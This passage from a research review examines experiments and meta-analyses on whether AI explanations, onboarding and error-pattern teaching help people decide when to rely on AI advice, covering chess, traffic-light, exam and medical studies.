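Together the four grandmasters gave 13 right answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. Chance alone would not often produce a rise that large, but all four received the lesson, so there was no control group to rule out other causes. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. The grandmasters may also have learned, more generally, that the expected answer was often a move they would normally reject. Giving half the players the two sets in reverse order would have controlled for differences in difficulty, and adding puzzles on ideas the lesson left out would have helped test for this more general learning.

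The grandmasters' comments give some evidence of understanding. They described the purpose of AlphaZero's moves in detail and called some of the ideas new or unnatural. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as a failure. The study makes it plausible that explanations can teach experts something new, but it doesn't show how much the grandmasters learned or whether they remembered any of it a month later.

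### Learning when the model fails

A person can become good at a task and still not know when to overrule a model. Lai and colleagues' tutorials were poorly suited to teaching people when to do so, because the model happened to be right on all ten examples. In Experiment 2, trained people who saw highlights and the model's verdict agreed with 77.5% of its right verdicts and 61.1% of its wrong ones. Those who also had the guidelines and were told that the model was about 86% accurate agreed with 80.7% and 70.5%. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 74.0%, but discrimination, the gap between agreement with right and wrong verdicts, fell from about 16 points to 10. Each group judged only about 220 wrong verdicts, so these figures are rough.

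Onboarding is training that prepares people to work with a particular model. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people worked through nine examples and wrote their own rules for when to defer to the AI. According to a later paper from the same research, only half of them accurately described the AI's weaknesses, and those people did significantly better than the rest.

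The later paper, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), therefore supplied the rules. Its program looks for groups of similar cases in which people tend to wrongly rely on a model or wrongly ignore it. A language model describes each group in words, and the program then looks for counterexamples to improve the description. The program narrowed one description from motorways at night to clear, uncongested motorways at night after finding a busy city street that also fitted the first version.

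In each lesson, people judged a case with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then read a description of the group the case came from, the accuracy of people and of the AI on that group, and advice on whether to use or ignore the AI for it. Afterwards they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks, finding traffic lights in blurred road photographs and answering multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5. Each of four groups received onboarding, live recommendations on whether to use the AI for the current case, both, or neither. All four groups could see the AI's answer, so the experiment measured how well people used it rather than what they could do alone.

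| Support beyond the AI's answer | Traffic lights: accuracy | Seconds per image | Exam questions: accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 7.8 | 75.0% | 23.6 |
| Onboarding | 82.6% | 5.9 | 74.4% | 21.0 |
| Live recommendations | 81.4% | 8.7 | 69.8% | 29.5 |
| Both | 79.9% | 7.6 | 73.7% | 22.9 |

In the traffic-light task, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) and made people faster. People with onboarding scored 82.6%, higher than the AI (79.0%) and people without AI (78.5%). Live recommendations appeared to help only people who had no onboarding. This resembles the illustration, where trained people gained little from extra on-screen help.

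It is less clear that the descriptions caused the improvement. Another group had simpler onboarding, with practice examples and feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this was not significantly better than no onboarding, and conclude that familiarity with the task can't explain the whole benefit. But scores after the two kinds of onboarding differed by only about two points, which could easily be due to chance, and the examples also came from different groups of cases. Practice with feedback may explain much of the benefit.

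On the exam questions, onboarding made no difference. People got 52.8% right alone and GPT-3.5 got 72.9%, so there were probably few kinds of question on which people could improve on its answers. GPT-3.5 also gave a short explanation with each answer, and some of these explanations included statements that it wasn't sure. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already spot some of its errors this way.

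Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons why the exam lessons had failed. They first checked whether the model's errors had a pattern that anyone could teach. A pattern is useful if it has high coverage, meaning that it accounts for a large share of the model's errors, and a high error ratio:

error ratio = wrong answers on cases that fit the pattern / right answers on those cases

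They counted a pattern as worth teaching if the error ratio was at least 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three. GPT-3.5's errors on the exam questions included such patterns, but the program that Mozannar and colleagues had used was not good at finding them.

Stringham and colleagues also argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of these lessons, because someone may correctly recognise that the model is likely to fail on a question but be unable to answer it themselves. When the researchers measured how well people could predict the model's successes and failures, teaching improved these predictions on a task where it had not improved accuracy.

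That is good evidence that people can learn where a model fails. But as with confidence scores, knowing this improves decisions only if people have a better alternative. A model that is right on only 67% of some kinds of cases is still more accurate than a person who gets 53% right alone, so that person would need a colleague or a better model.

Better models may also have fewer error patterns to teach people about. On a set of school mathematics problems, five patterns covered 37.6% of GPT-3.5's errors. For the newer GPT-4o, only one pattern met the threshold, and it covered 11.2% of the errors, so someone who learned it would still have no warning of the other 89%.

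### Training and review outside the laboratory

Hospitals, airlines and armed forces already train people on past or simulated cases and review decisions afterwards. Explanations are well suited to both uses because nobody is waiting for an answer. DARPA's programme also included reviewers, who need explanations after a decision, when operators have moved on. But there seems to be little or no published field evidence on whether staff do better after using explanations only in training or after-action review.

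*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 experiments on people working with AI and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right.

A hospital could test this without changing what doctors see during a shift. Doctors would review the same past cases each week, with the AI's recommendations and the eventual diagnoses, and a randomly chosen half of the doctors would also see the AI's explanations. After some months, both groups would diagnose new cases, first without the AI and then with recommendations that were sometimes wrong. The first test would show whether the explanations had made doctors better at diagnosing on their own, and the second whether they had helped doctors learn when to overrule the AI.

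## What pooled results show

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest benefit from explanations. A meta-analysis is more likely to detect one because it averages the results of many experiments. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. People who got advice with an explanation did much better than people who got no help, but hardly better than those who got the advice alone.

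### Explained advice against two baselines

Haag included experiments in which people chose between set options and saw an explanation while deciding. The explanations were feature attributions, similar examples or counterfactuals. Haag had to leave out another 82 articles because they had no comparison group of people working alone or with advice that came without an explanation.

Experiments differ in difficulty and in how widely people's scores vary, so Haag converted each result to a common scale:

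g = (average score with explained advice − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation of individual scores

| Explained advice compared with | Participants | Average g (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| Advice only | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

Suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Explained advice would then raise average accuracy by 5.2 points compared with no help. Adding an explanation to advice would raise it by 0.9 points, or about one more right answer in 110 decisions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explained advice does better than about 70% of people working alone, but only about 54% of people with unexplained advice.

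A company that tested its tool only against unaided staff could therefore credit the explanations with a solid benefit that probably came mostly from the advice. Subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 gives only a rough estimate of the advice's contribution, because the two averages come from partly different studies. But the same mistake is possible within a single study. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with 27 students, accuracy on the shape puzzles was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw its explanation. Explained advice looks almost 12 points better than no help, even though the explanation added nothing.

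I² is the share of variation between results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. A prediction interval is easier to interpret because it estimates the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall. An earlier paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), pooled nine articles and found an average effect of 0.07 for explained advice compared with advice alone, with a prediction interval from −0.59 to 0.74. A designer adding explanations to a new tool could therefore have expected anything from a substantial loss to a substantial gain.

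Haag's results vary less. Removing the five most unusual ones lowers I² from 50% to 15% and leaves the average at about 0.10. But removing extreme results nearly always makes the rest look more alike, and the extremes may be the cases a designer most needs to understand. Haag's collection includes a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar examples helped people notice a model's errors about the fat content of meals. It also includes a 2023 experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations sometimes led people to follow wrong predictions about whether borrowers would repay, leaving them worse off than people who saw the predictions without explanations.

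The two meta-analyses also differ on what counts as an explanation. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, one group saw a recommendation with a confidence score. The 2022 analysis counted this as explained advice, while Haag counted it as advice without an explanation. If confidence scores help people, Haag's classification makes explanations look less useful.

Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, had 4,302 online participants classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved performance. With groups of about 1,400, even a gain of 0.1 standard deviations would usually be statistically significant, so this result doesn't conflict with Haag's small average benefit.

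### Larger gains in weaker studies

Haag also used a standard tool for randomised trials to rate each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Seventeen studies had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. Researchers often didn't say how they had assigned people to groups, and often excluded participants after assigning them. Exclusions can distort a result if, for example, careless people are more likely to fail an attention check when they have an explanation to read. Removing them would leave the explanation group with a larger share of careful people than the comparison group.

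| Risk of bias | Average g, explained advice against advice only |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The differences between these averages are statistically significant (p = 0.02). The overall benefit was already tiny, and excluding the high-risk studies lowers the average only slightly, to 0.07 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.15). The result is no longer statistically significant, but the drop is too small to conclude that poor studies created the whole benefit.

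It is also uncertain whether bias caused the larger gains. Only four studies had a high risk of bias, and they may have used tasks or explanations that worked better. The pattern did not appear in the comparison with no help, where low-risk studies had a larger average (0.62) than studies with some concerns (0.37), though that difference could be due to chance. Haag leniently gave a low-risk rating to studies whose only problem was the lack of a published analysis plan. A separate test found no sign that researchers had published mainly favourable results.

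### No clear winner among explanation types

Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11 compared with advice alone, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The data are too imprecise to support Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. The confidence interval for examples runs from −0.14 to 0.27 and the one for counterfactuals from −0.26 to 0.21, so one type could be clearly better than another without the analysis detecting it. The comparison did not include written arguments from language models.

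Haag favors cognitive fit theory, which holds that people do better when the form of the information suits the task. That would explain why a highlighted path helped in the hard mazes but written directions to the same exit didn't. If fit matters most, averaging all highlights together and all examples together would hide its effect, because each group would mix good matches with bad ones. But the theory is hard to test by pooling results, because someone has to judge how well each explanation fits its task without knowing whether it worked.

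### More trust without much better decisions

Explanations may improve attitudes more than accuracy. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.195 between explainability and trust (confidence interval roughly 0.17 to 0.22). Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The authors call the correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the results section.

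A correlation of 0.195 corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in an experiment with two groups of equal size, more than four times Haag's average effect on accuracy. The comparison is rough since the two analyses used different studies. Correlations between questionnaire answers can also be misleading because someone who likes a system may rate it as both clear and trustworthy.

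Even if explanations raise trust, decisions might hardly improve, for two reasons. First, trust scores are only loosely related to behaviour, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.425 in the experiments described earlier. If explanations changed behaviour only by raising trust, their correlation with following advice would be roughly 0.195 times one of those figures, or between 0.05 and 0.08. Second, people who follow more advice will also follow more wrong advice, unless they can tell which advice is wrong.

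A positive correlation between explanations and trust also doesn't show that explanations improve calibration. Suppose people give a trust rating of 3 out of 5 both to a model that is right 95% of the time and to one that is right 55% of the time. If explanations raised both ratings to 4, the correlation would be positive, but people would still trust the two models equally.

| Illustration: average trust out of 5 | Better model | Worse model | Average change in trust |
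|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 3 | 3 | – |
| Explanations that reassure | 4 | 4 | +1 |
| Explanations that inform | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Reassuring explanations correlate positively with trust but leave people unable to tell good models from bad ones. Designers should prefer informative explanations, but these show no correlation overall because they raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones. By this measure, LIME's explanations would have counted as a failure in the husky experiment, where students rightly lost trust in a bad classifier. Atf and Lewis did not measure whether trust matched accuracy, and most of the studies they pooled used questionnaires.

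*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviews studies with clinicians, ten of which examined how explanations affected attitudes related to trust. Trust rose in four, fell in three and stayed the same in three. In two of the three studies where it fell, the AI had been explaining incorrect advice, so less trust was a good result. Of 13 studies that examined performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse. These counts ignore how large each study and each effect was, but they don't suggest that medical training makes explanations reliably useful.

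### Three ways to score the same behaviour

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Interventions helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results provide little evidence about professionals.

The counts cover far more than explanations. The helpful interventions included making people think before seeing advice and giving them a second opinion. The harmful ones included harder tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, neither of which is meant to help users. Raees and Papangelis list ordinary feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect, which fits the small average effect Haag found.

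The studies also scored reliance in different ways. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which is based only on the advice and the final decision. Ten used the appropriateness view, which applies Schemmer and colleagues' two measures and so counts only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Two used the dominance view, developed by Cabitza and colleagues, which measures whether the AI's influence did good or harm.

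| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | under-reliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |

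In the third row, the person accepts a correction they needed, which the dominance view calls "over-reliance" even though the advice was right.

Whether a study takes the traditional view or the appropriateness view can change its conclusion. Suppose someone receives wrong advice on ten cases. On six, they had already made the same mistake as the AI, and they keep their answer. On the other four, they started out right but switch to the wrong answer once. The traditional view gives an over-reliance rate of 70%, because seven of the ten final answers match the wrong advice. That figure partly reflects how hard the cases were, since it includes the six mistakes the person had already made. The appropriateness view gives a relative self-reliance of 75%, because the person kept three of their four right answers. From the same answers, one paper could report severe over-reliance and another could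 report good resistance to bad advice.

### People and AI against the better of the two

Before Haag's analysis, the best-known benchmark was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no complementary performance.

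Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should put less effort into both. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they compared studies that included explanations with studies that didn't, and those studies could differ in many ways. Haag's comparison with advice alone is a better test, since each experiment compared groups doing the same task. It supports low expectations for explanations in general, but not the conclusion that none are worth developing.

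Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People identifying fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a useful explanation would have to help less skilled people make that judgement.

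Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, which the second comparison requires. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is weak evidence that explanations help, because the comparison was with people who had no AI help rather than people who had AI advice without explanations, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests.

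### What the averages leave out

A small average effect can hide larger effects in opposite directions, such as the gain when advice was right and the loss when it was wrong in Khanna and colleagues' experiment. Any pooled average therefore depends partly on how accurate the researchers chose to make the AI. Haag could not test how factors such as the AI's accuracy or the validity of the explanations affected the results, because most studies didn't report these factors or differed too little on them.

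According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis was a single session of about 30 cases without practice. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback on whether answers were right. Among results with explanations, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when there was no feedback (g = −0.31). With feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

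This may mean that people need to find out when an explanation has misled them before they can use explanations well. But the positive figure comes from 24 results in at most ten papers, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Feedback also isn't enough on its own. Bansal and colleagues told people after every case whether they were right, and explanations still added nothing to a recommendation with a confidence score.

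The averages also don't show how explanations affect speed. Haag's cover only accuracy, so an explanation that raised accuracy by one point and doubled the time per case would count as a success. *AutoAnalysis* combines measures of speed, accuracy and quality in a single average, which can't show whether people gained one at the expense of another. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026), a review of 20 papers on explanations, reports that explanations slowed people down or increased mental effort in some of them.

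The averages are even less informative about how well explanations train people. Haag excluded 19 articles because participants saw no explanation during the task, including studies that gave explanations only afterwards to help people with later cases. An explanation that taught people something and was then removed, as in Lai and colleagues' tutorials, could be useful without contributing to Haag's average of 0.09.
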